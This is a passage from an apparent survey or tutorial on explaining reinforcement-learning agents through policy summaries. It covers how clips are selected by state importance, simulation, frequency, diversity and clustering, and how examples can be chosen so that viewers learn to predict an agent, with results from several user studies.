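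Estimation error makes this worse. Suppose all the actions in a state are equally good, but each Q-value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The expected gap between the highest and lowest estimates is about 1.7 with 3 actions and 5.0 with 100. Rarely tried actions tend to have the least accurate estimates, so the lowest estimate is likely to belong to one of them.

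Subtracting the average value from the best value fixes the example above, lowering the score from 60 to 0.6. It doesn't help if nearly all actions are absurd in every state, as with a program that writes text one word at a time. Then it makes more sense to compare only plausible actions, such as the five the policy rates most highly.

With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, there is no finite list of actions to compare. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) notes that the earlier summary methods it reviews all relied on discrete actions. Huang and colleagues handled this by dividing the steering range into 200 evenly spaced actions. This is practical for one control but not for many. A robot arm with six joints and 200 settings for each would have 6.4 × 10¹³ combinations.

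If the agent has a network that estimates the Q-value of any action, the analyst can draw a few hundred random actions and subtract their average value from that of the agent's own choice. The average converges as the sample grows, whereas the difference between the best and worst values would depend on how many actions the analyst drew, because larger samples tend to include worse actions.

Another option is to ignore actions and compare state values. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes summaries that pick out states whose value V(s) is higher or lower than that of their neighbours. This finds situations that are good or bad for the agent, which may not be the ones where its choice matters. In the ghost game, square 7 is worth 15 points with the ghost in the doorway and 17 without it. It would be hard to tell from this 2-point difference that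 the wrong move there loses 36 points.

### When the agent misjudges what matters

A badly trained agent may not have learned which situations are dangerous. If it has never learned what ghosts do, for example, its Q-values in front of one will be nearly equal, and the summary will leave the scene out. Amir and Amir suspect a similar problem in their own experiment, where people clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips only for the best-trained agent. Another possible explanation they give is that weak agents have fewer skills to show.

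Viewers are unlikely to notice when a critical state is missing. In the first of their two studies, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people hand-made sets of critical states from the game Pong. Trust ratings dropped significantly when the set included a wrong action, but not when it left out a critical state.

One way to check the Q-values is to compare the estimate for each action the agent took with the return that followed in the recording. Large, consistent differences mean that the estimates are poor. This tests only the actions the agent chose, so even if those estimates match the returns well, the estimates for other actions could be wrong.

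If the estimates are poor, the analyst can score the states with a stronger agent's Q-values, as Torrey and Taylor did when they used the teacher's values instead of the student's. These values show how much is at stake for a competent player, since they estimate the return if the stronger agent takes over after the first action. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents. Because each agent's scores have their own scale, averaging the states' ranks is better than averaging the raw scores.

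An agent's mistaken scores can also be worth showing. In the driving study, the critical states of the worse policy included some in which little was at stake, and Huang and colleagues treat such errors as a sign that the agent has failed to learn something basic. Viewers need states chosen by the agent's own estimates to see these errors, and states chosen by better estimates to see how the agent handles real danger. An analyst with room for ten clips could show five of each, labelled by type.

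### Measuring the stakes by simulation

Some agents have no Q-values. Many training methods produce only a policy, or a policy with an estimate of V(s). If there is a state-value estimate and a simulator, one step of simulation is enough to recover a Q-value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this formula without the discount in a small version of Pac-Man. The most important states were those with Pac-Man right next to food, because eating it or turning away makes a large immediate difference. This shows a weakness of best minus worst, since we wouldn't expect Pac-Man to need guidance in those states.

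With a simulator, the analyst can also do without value estimates altogether. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment as the reward the agent can expect to lose if n random actions replace its own:

c(t, n) = expected return under the policy − expected return with n random actions first

To estimate it, they save the state at time t, let the agent continue normally, and record the return. They then reload the state many times, force n random actions each time, hand control back to the agent, and average the returns. If the environment itself is random, the normal run needs repeating too.

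Discounting lets the runs stop early. If rewards behave similarly over time, stopping after h steps misses a fraction γʰ of the effect. With γ = 0.99, keeping this below 1% takes 459 steps. One hundred repetitions would need about 46,000 simulated steps per state, which is too many for every state in a recording but manageable for the 50 highest-scoring ones.

With n = 1 and an agent that takes its best action, this equals best minus average, but calculated from simulated returns instead of the agent's estimates. Larger values of n measure the effect of several random actions in a row, which none of the Q-value gaps can. On square 6 of the ghost game, just before the doorway square, one random action loses an average of 0.5 points. Two in a row lose 5.5, because the second may send the player into the ghost.

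This also guards against reading too much into a low score. A Q-value estimates the return from taking one action and acting well afterwards, and *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that small losses can add up when an agent keeps making the wrong choice. Waiting once on the open path loses one point, but a player that waits every time never finishes the game.

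Grushin and colleagues also used the simulations to calibrate a quick-to-compute score based on the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions. For each value of the score, they worked out how many random actions the agent could probably take without losing more than a set amount, and called this number the safety margin. For one agent playing the shooting game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of its losses, so even an imperfect score can be a good guide to which decisions matter.

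### Ranking decisions from wins and losses

Simulating each state separately is expensive. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, test many states in the same run and need no Q-values or access to the agent's network. They adapted a technique from software testing that finds bugs by comparing which lines of code run in passing and failing tests:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a definition of success, such as scoring at least X points.
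2. Group very similar states together, for example by rounding their numbers or shrinking the image.
3. Run the agent. Whenever it reaches a new group of states, decide at random whether to let it act or to substitute the default action, and keep to that decision for the rest of the run.
4. Record whether the run succeeded, and repeat many times.
5. Rank a group highly if runs tend to succeed when the agent acts there and fail when the default replaces it.

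The agent's choice in a state matters if 90 of 100 runs succeed with it and only 30 of 100 succeed with the default action, but it probably doesn't if the numbers are 62 and 60. Pouget and colleagues combine four standard formulas for turning such counts into a score. The formulas give high scores to lines of code that run in failing tests, so an implementer has to treat the default action, rather than the agent's own, as the suspect code.

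To check the ranking, they built simplified policies that use the agent's action in the top-ranked states and the default everywhere else. The table shows how much of the original policy they had to keep to recover 90% of its performance, compared with a random ranking:

| Task | States kept, by importance | States kept, at random | Steps using the agent's action, by importance | Steps using the agent's action, at random |
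|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Atlantis | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The clearest success is CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, where the agent's decisions matter in fewer than a quarter of steps. In Atlantis, the simplified policy drops half the states but still relies on the agent almost all the time. In six of the 23 Atari games, the simplified policies never reached 90%. Pouget and colleagues attribute this to grouping states too finely, so that many states that come up later never appear in the test runs and have no score.

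Pouget and colleagues' ranking is based on correlations, so a harmless state can score highly if it tends to occur in the same runs as a critical one. McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, instead estimate the effect of each decision directly, as the difference in expected reward between the agent's action and a random one. On 20 small mazes with lava, their simplified policies did about as well as those based on the correlational ranking, so there is little evidence yet that estimating effects directly works better.

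### Important states are often unusual ones

In CartPole, the pole spends most of its time near upright, but Pouget and colleagues found that the agent's decisions matter most when the pole is close to falling. A competent agent generally avoids situations where one mistake would be ruinous, so a summary of high-stakes moments mostly shows what the agent seldom does. Milani and colleagues make a similar criticism, and add that in complex environments the selected moments may be so far apart that viewers can't see how they fit together.

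Even in a modest recording of 50,000 steps, five clips of 40 states each cover only 0.4% of the steps, and the algorithm has chosen them for being extreme. Picking the highest of so many scores also favours states where the agent's estimates are badly wrong. Simulating the top few dozen candidates before making the clips would remove most of these states.

Two agents may differ mostly outside high-stakes moments. When Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a poor CartPole policy, they found that the two agreed on 80% of actions in the top 10% of states, and that most of the difference lay in lower-ranked states. They suggest that agents learn the most important decisions first. If so, clips of those decisions could make a mediocre agent look good. However, this was a preliminary test on one simple task, and in Amir and Amir's Pac-Man experiments, seeing important moments did help people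 tell agents apart.

A simple precaution is to label each clip with the share of steps in the ordinary runs that scored at least as high. For a clip of the careful agent waiting in front of the ghost, the label would be 10%.

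## Selecting episodes by frequency and diversity

High-stakes clips leave out most of what an agent does, so an analyst who wants to show its ordinary behaviour has to choose clips in another way. Suppose a recording of a maze game contains 100 episodes of four kinds:

| Kind of episode | Episodes | Highest state importance |
|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 80 | 1 |
| Ghost near a junction | 12 | 40 |
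| Chase | 7 | 45 |
| Cornered | 1 | 60 |

The viewer has time for three clips, each from a different episode, so k = 3. Choosing by importance alone gives the cornered episode and two chases, but those two kinds make up only 8% of the episodes.

### Frequency sampling

Frequency sampling draws clips uniformly at random from the runs. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that this amounts to choosing states by how likely they are to come up. The method requires no Q-values and no judgement about which states matter. The mix of clips matches the mix of play on average, so the method is the natural baseline for "typical" in the sense of what the agent does most of the time.

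A viewer sees only one summary, though, not the average of many. In the example, all three clips show an open corridor in 51% of summaries. A ghost near a junction appears in 32%, a chase in 20% and the cornered episode in 3%.

Sampling individual steps also gives different results from sampling episodes. If every step is equally likely to be drawn, a 1,000-step episode is ten times as likely to supply a clip as a 100-step episode. The clips then reflect how much playing time each type of episode takes up, not how often it occurs.

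Septon and colleagues made ten random summaries of each agent in a motorway-driving task and five of each in Pac-Man, because a single draw may be unusually good or bad. They asked people to work out which rewards an agent cared about most, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. In Pac-Man, people did better with clips chosen for importance and diversity than with clips sampled by frequency. On the motorway, choosing clips for importance made no significant difference. Septon and colleagues suggest that motorway driving allows few distinct behaviours, so almost any clips would do. In both tasks, bar charts of the rewards the agent expected helped people more than a better choice of clips did.

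### Measuring how alike two clips are

Three clips of the same corridor tell a viewer little more than one. To stop near-duplicates from using up the budget, the analyst needs a distance, a number that is small when two states or trajectories are alike. If each state is a list of n numbers, the usual choice is the Euclidean distance:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

The features first need a common scale, or a game score in the thousands will outweigh a feature that is 1 when a ghost is edible and 0 when it isn't. Comparing pixels can also understate important differences. Two frames with Pac-Man beside a ghost are nearly identical whether the ghost is edible or deadly, even though Pac-Man should do the opposite in each case.

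The analyst can compare whole trajectories by averaging each feature over time, which is simple but loses the order of events. REACT, the evolutionary search described earlier, matches each state on one trajectory to the nearest state on the other. Dynamic time warping keeps the order by stretching one sequence to fit the pace of the other.

### HIGHLIGHTS-DIV

Amir and Amir added diversity to HIGHLIGHTS by changing its replacement rule:

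1. Run the agent and score the importance of each state, with the same rolling list and waiting period as before.
2. Until the summary has k clips, add the current state.
3. Once it is full, find the state s′ in the summary that is most similar to the current state s.
4. If I(s) is greater than I(s′), replace the clip around s′ with a clip around s. Otherwise discard s.

Under the original rule, a new clip replaces the least important clip. Here it can replace only the clip it most resembles, so a less important clip can remain if no similar, more important clip appears.

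The result depends on the order in which states arrive. To see why, we can place the four kinds of episode on a line, with the corridor at 0, the junction at 6, the chase at 8 and the cornered episode at 9. We treat each episode as one candidate and all episodes of the same kind as identical.

Suppose the first three episodes, a corridor, a junction and a chase, fill the summary. When the cornered episode arrives, its nearest neighbour is the chase, which it replaces because 60 is greater than 45. Later chases are closest to the cornered episode and do not replace it. The final summary has one corridor, one junction and one cornered episode.

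Suppose the first three episodes are all corridors. The first episode with a ghost replaces one of them. Every later ghost episode is closer to the ghost clip than to a corridor clip, so it can replace only the ghost clip, and the cornered episode ends up in that place. The other two places still hold identical corridor clips, because no similar episode is more important. If the episodes come in random order, the first three are all corridors 51% of the time.

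This happens because the first k states enter without any comparison, and each later state is considered for only one place. The original rule keeps the top k regardless of the order in which states are encountered, apart from ties and the effects of the waiting period.

As with the waiting rule, the analyst can avoid the problem by choosing from saved recordings, most important candidates first. This time, the analyst skips any candidate that is closer than a distance δ to a clip already chosen. The order of arrival no longer matters, but the choice of δ does:

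| δ | Clips selected |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cornered, chase, chase |
| 0.5 | Cornered, chase, junction |
| 2.5 | Cornered, junction, corridor |

With δ = 0, this method selects clips by importance alone. With δ = 0.5, it selects one clip per kind in order of importance and leaves out the corridor, where the agent spends 80 out of 100 episodes. The corridor is included only when δ is large enough that being cornered counts as a kind of chase.

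### Whether diversity helped people

In a follow-up with 48 people, Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on the same three Pac-Man agents. On the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, the odds of choosing the better agent were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. There was no significant difference on the other two pairs. People did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair than in the first experiment, which may have inflated the ratio. But the difference was still significant when Amir and Amir pooled the plain HIGHLIGHTS results from both experiments.

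People were also more confident with the diverse summaries on the hardest and easiest pairs. Across all three pairs, the odds of a correct choice were 5.15 times as high with diverse summaries as with random clips, and 3.06 times as high with plain HIGHLIGHTS.

When explaining their choices on the hardest pair, people often mentioned a clip of a ghost catching the weaker agent or one of the stronger agent eating ghosts. Variety should help in this way. But everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of each agent, so the result may depend on one or two clips. Because the algorithm is order-dependent, another 50 games might not have produced them.

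### Interestingness elements

Importance is only one reason to look at a state. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select clips using several statistics that are easy to collect while an agent runs. They count how often it visits state s, written n(s), how often it takes action a there, n(s, a), and how often state s′ follows, n(s, a, s′). Dividing the third count by the second estimates the probability of that transition. They also save the agent's Q-values and state values, and use all of this to find four types of "interestingness element":

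- Frequent and infrequent situations are the states with the most and fewest visits.
- Certain and uncertain situations are those where the agent nearly always takes the same action, or spreads its choices over many. The score is the entropy of its actions divided by the logarithm of the number of actions, so it runs from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all actions equally often).
- Maxima and minima are states whose value is at least as high, or at least as low, as that of every state seen to follow them.
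- Sequences are the likeliest paths from a minimum to a maximum, and show how the agent gets out of a difficult situation.

For each of the first three types, they prefer the most extreme states and show ten steps on either side. When a new candidate arrives and the summary is full, they keep whichever k of the k + 1 clips have the highest value of

(largest distance between any two clips) × (smallest distance between any two clips)

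Two identical clips make the second factor, and so the whole score, zero. The experiment measured the distance between clips as the difference in game score, to get clips from different stages of the game. A side effect is that clips of the agent crossing a road and crossing a river count as duplicates if the game score is the same.

Clips of frequent situations show the most visited states, whereas frequency sampling gives every state a chance of selection in proportion to its visits. Visit counts are also useful only when states repeat. The agents in this study saw only four features with six possible values each, which allows at most 1,296 states, but an agent that plays from images might never see exactly the same input twice.

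Sequeira and Gervasio's study used three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. One agent was well tuned. Another detected cars from too far away and was overcautious. The third had such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river. Each participant saw six of eleven kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips. The researchers analysed the answers of 77 people.

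The table shows how far people's answers were from the game records for six of the summaries, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (completely different). The first two columns of scores are averages over the three agents. The last two measure whether people judged the agents correctly relative to one another.

| Clips shown | Where it spends time | Where it needs practice | Levels it reaches | Help it needs |
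|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Six clips of different types | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

After watching only frequent clips, people judged accurately how far the agents get but poorly which ones need help. After watching only infrequent clips, they were better at judging which agents need help than how far they get. The summary made of half frequent and half infrequent clips was the only one of the eleven to score below 0.3 in every column. A single sequence of at most 80 steps came close, and people were most confident in their answers after watching it.

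The six-clip mixture had one clip each of frequent, infrequent, certain, uncertain, maximum and minimum situations. People who saw it were good at identifying where the agents spend time, but they were the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think that so many types of moment confused people, and that the uncertain and infrequent clips made the agents look worse than they were. They suggest adding short descriptions of what each clip is meant to show, along with figures on overall performance.

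No summary showed people what was wrong with the agent that feared water. They thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was jumping onto the logs in the river. Its behaviour varied so little that the different statistics all picked out much the same thing.

The visit counts covered 2,000 training episodes and 2,000 test episodes, but the clips came only from the test episodes. The counts may therefore include situations that the agents had since learned to avoid. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* also criticises this line of work for relying only on user studies for evaluation, which makes results hard to scale up or compare.

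### Measures for deep networks

*IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), the successor to this work, replaces visit counts with measures that don't require states to repeat. It estimates how familiar a state is to the agent by comparing several separately trained models' predictions of what happens next. If the models agree, the agent has probably had plenty of experience with similar states. Only some training methods produce such models. Other measures include the agent's confidence in its action, the value of the state, whether that value is rising or falling, and how far the latest reward differs from what the agent expected. Each measure gives a number from −1 to 1 at every step, and the analyst can sort recordings by any of them.

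They recorded 1,000 runs each of agents playing Breakout, controlling a one-legged robot and fighting battles in StarCraft II, but did not test the results on people. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, a run lasted until the agent lost a life. They averaged each measure over the run and grouped runs with similar averages into five clusters. The last column below is the number of runs multiplied by their average length, as a share of the total:

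| What happens in the cluster | Share of runs | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the game, little progress | 45% | 13% |
| Early in the game, long run with a high score | 23% | 73% |
| Ball gets above the wall and destroys it from there | 7% | 6% |
| Few bricks left, agent loses its last lives | 19% | 7% |
| Few bricks left, agent misses a ball on the right | 6% | 1% |

An analyst could show one clip from each cluster. Early failures are the most common kind of run, but the agent spends nearly three-quarters of its playing time in long, high-scoring runs. Some of that time may be wasted, because Sequeira and Gervasio note that the agent often gets stuck bouncing the ball in a loop when few bricks remain.

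The third and fifth clusters contain 70 and 63 runs, and within each cluster every run has the same score and length. The agent was apparently repeating itself exactly, which a viewer could easily have missed in a random selection of clips.

### Clustering by the network's activations

The clusters so far rely on measures that a person designed. Another option is to compare what happens inside the agent's network. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, did this for Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough energy to climb out:

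1. They ran the trained policy from 100 starting states, evenly spaced over the possible positions and speeds.
2. At each step, they recorded the 64 outputs (activations) of the network's second-to-last layer.
3. They compressed these to 13 numbers using PaCMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together and preserve the overall layout.
4. They cut each trajectory wherever its direction changed sharply, and used an algorithm called TRACLUS to group pieces that were close together and ran in similar directions.
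5. They assigned leftover pieces to the nearest cluster.

Without the compression in step 3, there were 17 clusters, some of which mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. With it there were 42, and most looked more consistent. One of the inconsistent clusters revealed a flaw in the policy. From one starting state, the car first accelerated right, as if to climb straight out, then went back to gain more speed. When Remman and Lekkas forced it to accelerate left on the first step, its return rose from 17 to 22. They found a second flaw where a different opening raised the return from 37 to 41. They acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found such flaws without clustering in such a simple environment.

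Clustering by activations groups situations that the agent treats alike, which may not be the ones a person would group. As with Q-values, a summary built this way can leave out a danger that the agent has never learned about. Clustering by visible features as well would guard against this.

Forty-two clusters are also too many for a set of clips. Because the starting states were evenly spaced, cluster sizes don't show which clusters are common in ordinary runs.

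Remman and Lekkas clustered pieces of trajectories because one episode can contain several behaviours. Rishav, Nath and colleagues make the same argument in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They train a network to turn short stretches of states and actions into a limited set of codes, then group codes that are similar or often follow one another. The published formula for the strength of the link between two codes is worth checking before implementation, because it adds a multiple of the squared distance between them and so links dissimilar codes more strongly unless that multiple is negative.

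### Giving each clip its share

Clustering makes room for rare behaviour by ignoring how often each kind comes up. This can be the purpose. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits readable rules to a policy, clusters states so that heavily visited regions, such as those near the start, don't dominate the fit. In a summary of typical behaviour, however, the analyst has to put the frequencies back. Here are four ways to choose three clips from the maze recording:

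| Rule | Clips | Share of episodes that are of the kinds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency sampling (most likely result) | Three corridors | 80% |
| Importance alone | Cornered, two chases | 8% |
| One per kind, most important first | Cornered, chase, junction | 20% |
| One per kind, most common first | Corridor, junction, chase | 99% |

The last rule covers nearly everything, but a viewer who gives its three clips equal weight will think that the agent spends two-thirds of its episodes near ghosts, when the true figure is 20%. Three clips cannot show the rare kinds of episode in their true proportions, so each clip should have a short label giving the share of episodes it represents, such as "80 of 100 episodes were like this one". None of the user studies above tested such labels, but they take almost no time to read.

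The shares come from assigning every ordinary episode to the clip it most resembles and counting separately any that are too far from all of them. A clip from a run with an unusual starting state may be labelled "0 of 100". Giving counts instead of percentages also shows the viewer how little evidence there is for rare kinds of episode. One cornered episode in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

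For each kind of situation, the medoid, which is the episode with the smallest total distance to the others in its cluster, is usually a better example clip than the most important episode. The most important corridor episode, for instance, is likely to be unusual. For a dangerous kind of situation, the most important episode may be more useful, as long as its label gives the reason for including it.

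### Setting the distance and the number of clips

The published summaries offer only rough guidance on k. Amir and Amir used five clips, Sequeira and Gervasio mostly four, and Septon and colleagues five or eight. None varied the number while keeping the selection method fixed. Statistical measures can suggest how many clusters the data contain, but not how many clips a person can take in. In Breakout, the silhouette coefficient, which is high when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one, favoured 14 clusters, but Sequeira and Gervasio used five because this gave a better balance between the number of clusters and their sizes. Rishav and colleagues instead use the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of a matrix describing the links between their codes.

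It therefore makes sense to settle the distance first and let k follow from it:

1. Decide whether to compare whole episodes or shorter pieces. If episodes usually contain several behaviours, use pieces, and give shares of pieces or steps instead of episodes.
2. List the features a viewer would use to tell situations apart, and divide each by its standard deviation so that they have a common scale.
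3. Draw about 30 pairs of clips, including some that are close and some that are far apart. Ask someone who knows the task whether each pair shows the same kind of situation. If the distance disagrees with many of the answers, change the features.
4. Set δ at the distance that best separates the "same" pairs from the "different" ones, and cluster the ordinary runs with it.
5. Order the clusters by size and take the largest until they cover 95% of the episodes. Then add any remaining cluster with high state importance. The number of clusters is k.
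6. If k is more than the viewer has time for, merge the clusters that are closest together and recalculate the shares.
7. Repeat the clustering on two random halves of the recording. If a large cluster appears in only one half, record more runs or use fewer clusters.

In the maze recording, the three largest kinds cover 99% of the episodes and the cornered episode is added for its importance, so k = 4. If the viewer has time for only three clips, the chases and the cornered episode can be merged because they are the most similar kinds. The labels are then 80 for the corridor, 12 for the junction and 8 for the chases, with a note that the agent ended up cornered in one of those eight.

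## Choosing examples so that people can predict an agent or tell two agents apart

Labelled clips that show behaviours in proportion to how often they occur describe what an agent usually does, but viewers often need to know something more specific. A warehouse worker who shares a floor with a robot has to predict where it will go next, including in layouts that no clip showed. A buyer trying out two robots needs clips that show how they differ.

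### Choosing examples from which a viewer could rebuild the policy

To help with prediction, an analyst can treat the viewer as a kind of learning algorithm. The viewer sees a few examples, generalises from them, and ends up with a guess about what the agent does everywhere else. If the analyst can write down how the viewer generalises, a computer can try different sets of examples and keep the set that leads to the best guess. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write this as choosing the set T of k examples that maximises

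ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

Here M is the model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy that this viewer would reconstruct from T, and π is the agent's real policy. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for example by the share of unseen states in which they choose the same action. This definition can be used to rank sets of clips, unlike the basic definition of the summarisation task, but the ranking depends on an assumption about how people reconstruct a policy.

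Lage and colleagues consider two kinds of viewer. One uses imitation learning, copying the agent's action from the most similar states in the examples without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, inferring the agent's rewards from its behaviour and then predicting that in a new state it will do whatever would earn the most reward.

A small example shows why the difference matters. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, use a delivery robot that loses 1 point per step and a further 3 for each patch of mud it crosses. Suppose its 100 recorded deliveries are of three kinds and the viewer has time for two clips:

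| Delivery | Mud patches on direct route | Extra steps to go round | What the robot does | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle, short way round | 1 | 2 | Goes round | 10 |
| Puddle, long way round | 1 | 4 | Goes through | 30 |
| Bog | 5 | 6 | Goes round | 60 |

The imitator finds the clip most similar to the new delivery in number of patches and extra steps, and predicts that the robot will do what it did in that clip. The goal-inferring viewer knows that the robot weighs mud against extra steps, but not how many extra steps it would take to avoid a patch. The next table shows how many deliveries each viewer would predict correctly after seeing each pair of clips. For the goal-inferring viewer, it counts only the deliveries for which the robot's choice can be deduced from the clips.

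| Clips shown | Imitator | Goal-inferring viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both puddles | 40 | 100 |
| Long-way puddle and bog | 90 | 90 |
| Short-way puddle and bog | 70 | 70 |

From the two puddles, the goal-inferring viewer learns that crossing a patch is at least as bad for the robot as taking 2 extra steps and at most as bad as taking 4. Crossing five patches must then be at least as bad as taking 10, so the robot will take 6 extra steps to avoid the bog. This pair of examples is the best for the goal-inferring viewer but the worst for the imitator, who notices only that the bog is more like the long-way puddle than the short-way one and wrongly expects the robot to wade through.

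### Selecting the clips

To model an imitator, Lage and colleagues link every state to the others, with stronger links between more similar states, and spread the actions in the examples along these links to predict the actions in the remaining states. They choose the examples greedily, trying each state in turn, counting the wrong predictions, and keeping the state that leaves the fewest, until they have k examples.

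For a goal-inferring viewer, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features such as mud and steps, with weights w. If the agent takes action a in state s, then for every alternative action b,

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) lists the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes a and then follows its policy. Each inequality rules out some weights. The short-way puddle, for instance, rules out any price of mud below two steps.

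Lage and colleagues select clips with a method from Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). It lists the inequalities that the whole policy implies about the reward weights, then greedily picks trajectories until they cover the list. How much a clip reveals can depend heavily on its starting state. In a grid of six squares, Brown and Niekum's agent takes a longer route to avoid a grey square. A clip from one start leaves it possible that grey squares are no worse than white ones, while a clip from the top right corner narrows down the weights as far as the complete policy would.

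This method requires a list of the features that matter, a model of how the environment responds, and an agent that acts optimally for some weighting of those features. The last requirement makes the method less useful for finding an agent's mistakes, because a viewer who has inferred the agent's weighting will predict competent behaviour even in states where the agent fails. The method is better suited to conveying the priorities of an agent that already works well.

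### Predicting a car's driving

People do not reason exactly, and Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tested how much that matters in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. Their simulated car drove on a three-lane road with one other car, in 21,216 possible traffic situations. They selected clips for several imaginary viewers who infer the car's reward function from its driving. An exact viewer discards every reward function that would not have produced precisely the trajectory in the clip. More forgiving viewers keep a reward function if, for example, its best trajectory stays physically close to the one they saw.

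The exact viewer needed only one clip, because every other candidate reward function would have produced a slightly different trajectory in that clip. Real people probably wouldn't notice such small differences. After watching the clips chosen for one of these viewers, participants saw six new situations and picked the car's trajectory from four options in each. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and this rating was scored as negative if they were wrong. The analysis covered 161 people.

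Clips chosen for a modelled viewer who can't distinguish nearby trajectories worked best, and significantly better than the single clip chosen for an exact viewer. Most of the other models of an inexact viewer hardly improved on that single clip. Showing more clips didn't in itself help, since the number of clips was almost uncorrelated with people's scores (r = 0.03).

However, even the best model's clips did not work significantly better than eight randomly chosen situations. Huang and colleagues found a likely reason. People who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, were worse at predicting a merge behind than people who saw no merging. They apparently concluded that the car always merges in front.

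The researchers therefore changed the algorithm so that, once no further clip would noticeably improve the imaginary viewer's guess, it adds the best clip of each driving strategy it has not yet shown. With this change, the clips did beat the random ones, but only just (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons). Random clips that covered every strategy did not beat the ordinary random clips.

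The evidence for modelling the viewer is therefore weak, but there is better support for showing both strategies. A count of helpful clips, with a penalty for showing only the opposite strategy, correlated strongly with people's scores (r = 0.83), although Huang and colleagues devised the count after looking at the results. If an agent acts in two different ways in the same kind of situation, it seems wise to show a clip of each.

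### When the clips suit a different kind of viewer

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when the analyst guesses wrong about the viewer. One of their agents treats simulated HIV patients, choosing whether to give each of two drugs on the basis of six measurements. Another moves around a 9 × 9 grid in which the colour of a square determines its reward. This is how often simulated viewers predicted the agent's action correctly in states they had not seen:

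| Task | Clips selected for | Imitator | Goal-inferring viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitator | 89% | 44% |
| HIV treatment | Goal-inferring viewer | 76% | 91% |
| Coloured grid | Imitator | 63% | 20% |
| Coloured grid | Goal-inferring viewer | 24% | 91% |

Simulated viewers did much worse with clips chosen for the other type of viewer, especially in the grid. The gaps are probably larger than usual because Lage and colleagues, who were choosing summaries for a human study, picked only summaries that showed this pattern. In a small Pac-Man game, however, the simulated goal-inferring viewer did about as well with the imitator's clips as with its own.

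In the human study, 147 online workers each saw one of the four summaries and predicted nine actions. On the HIV task, people who saw the imitator's examples were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for those who saw the goal-inferring viewer's examples and 25% for guessing. When asked how they made their predictions, 78% described matching new patients to similar ones, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. Part of the gap may come from format, since the imitator's examples were separate patients and the others were three-step sequences, which are harder to search.

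In the grid, the two summaries led to nearly identical accuracy, 38% and 37%. The viewer's approach mattered more. People who described inferring a goal averaged 66%, compared with 27% for those who described copying, although only 31 people gave answers clear enough to classify. People also used features that neither model included. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, even though the instructions said it navigated by colour alone.

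People probably infer goals when they can see a map and plan a route, and copy the examples when they don't know how actions lead to results, as with unfamiliar drugs. An analyst can check by asking a few people to make predictions from a draft summary and explain their reasoning. If they copy, representative examples of each common kind of situation work well. If they reason about penalties, close calls such as the two puddles will help more.

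### Adding tests and wrong answers

A fixed set of clips can't adapt to a viewer who has misunderstood one of them. Lee and colleagues turn the summary into a lesson that adapts to the viewer's answers. In their delivery example, the first clip shows the robot taking two extra steps to avoid mud. The second shows it crossing mud when going round would take four extra steps. The viewer then draws the robot's route on a new map. After a wrong answer, the program shows the correct route, gives another clip aimed at the misunderstanding, and tests the viewer again.

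To choose the next clip, the program keeps a large set of beliefs the viewer might hold about the rewards. It gives less weight to beliefs that conflict with a clip the viewer has seen or a wrong answer the viewer has given, since a wrong answer indicates what the viewer probably believes. In Lee and colleagues' user study, this reduced people's regret by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the number of points a person's predicted route would lose relative to the robot's own.

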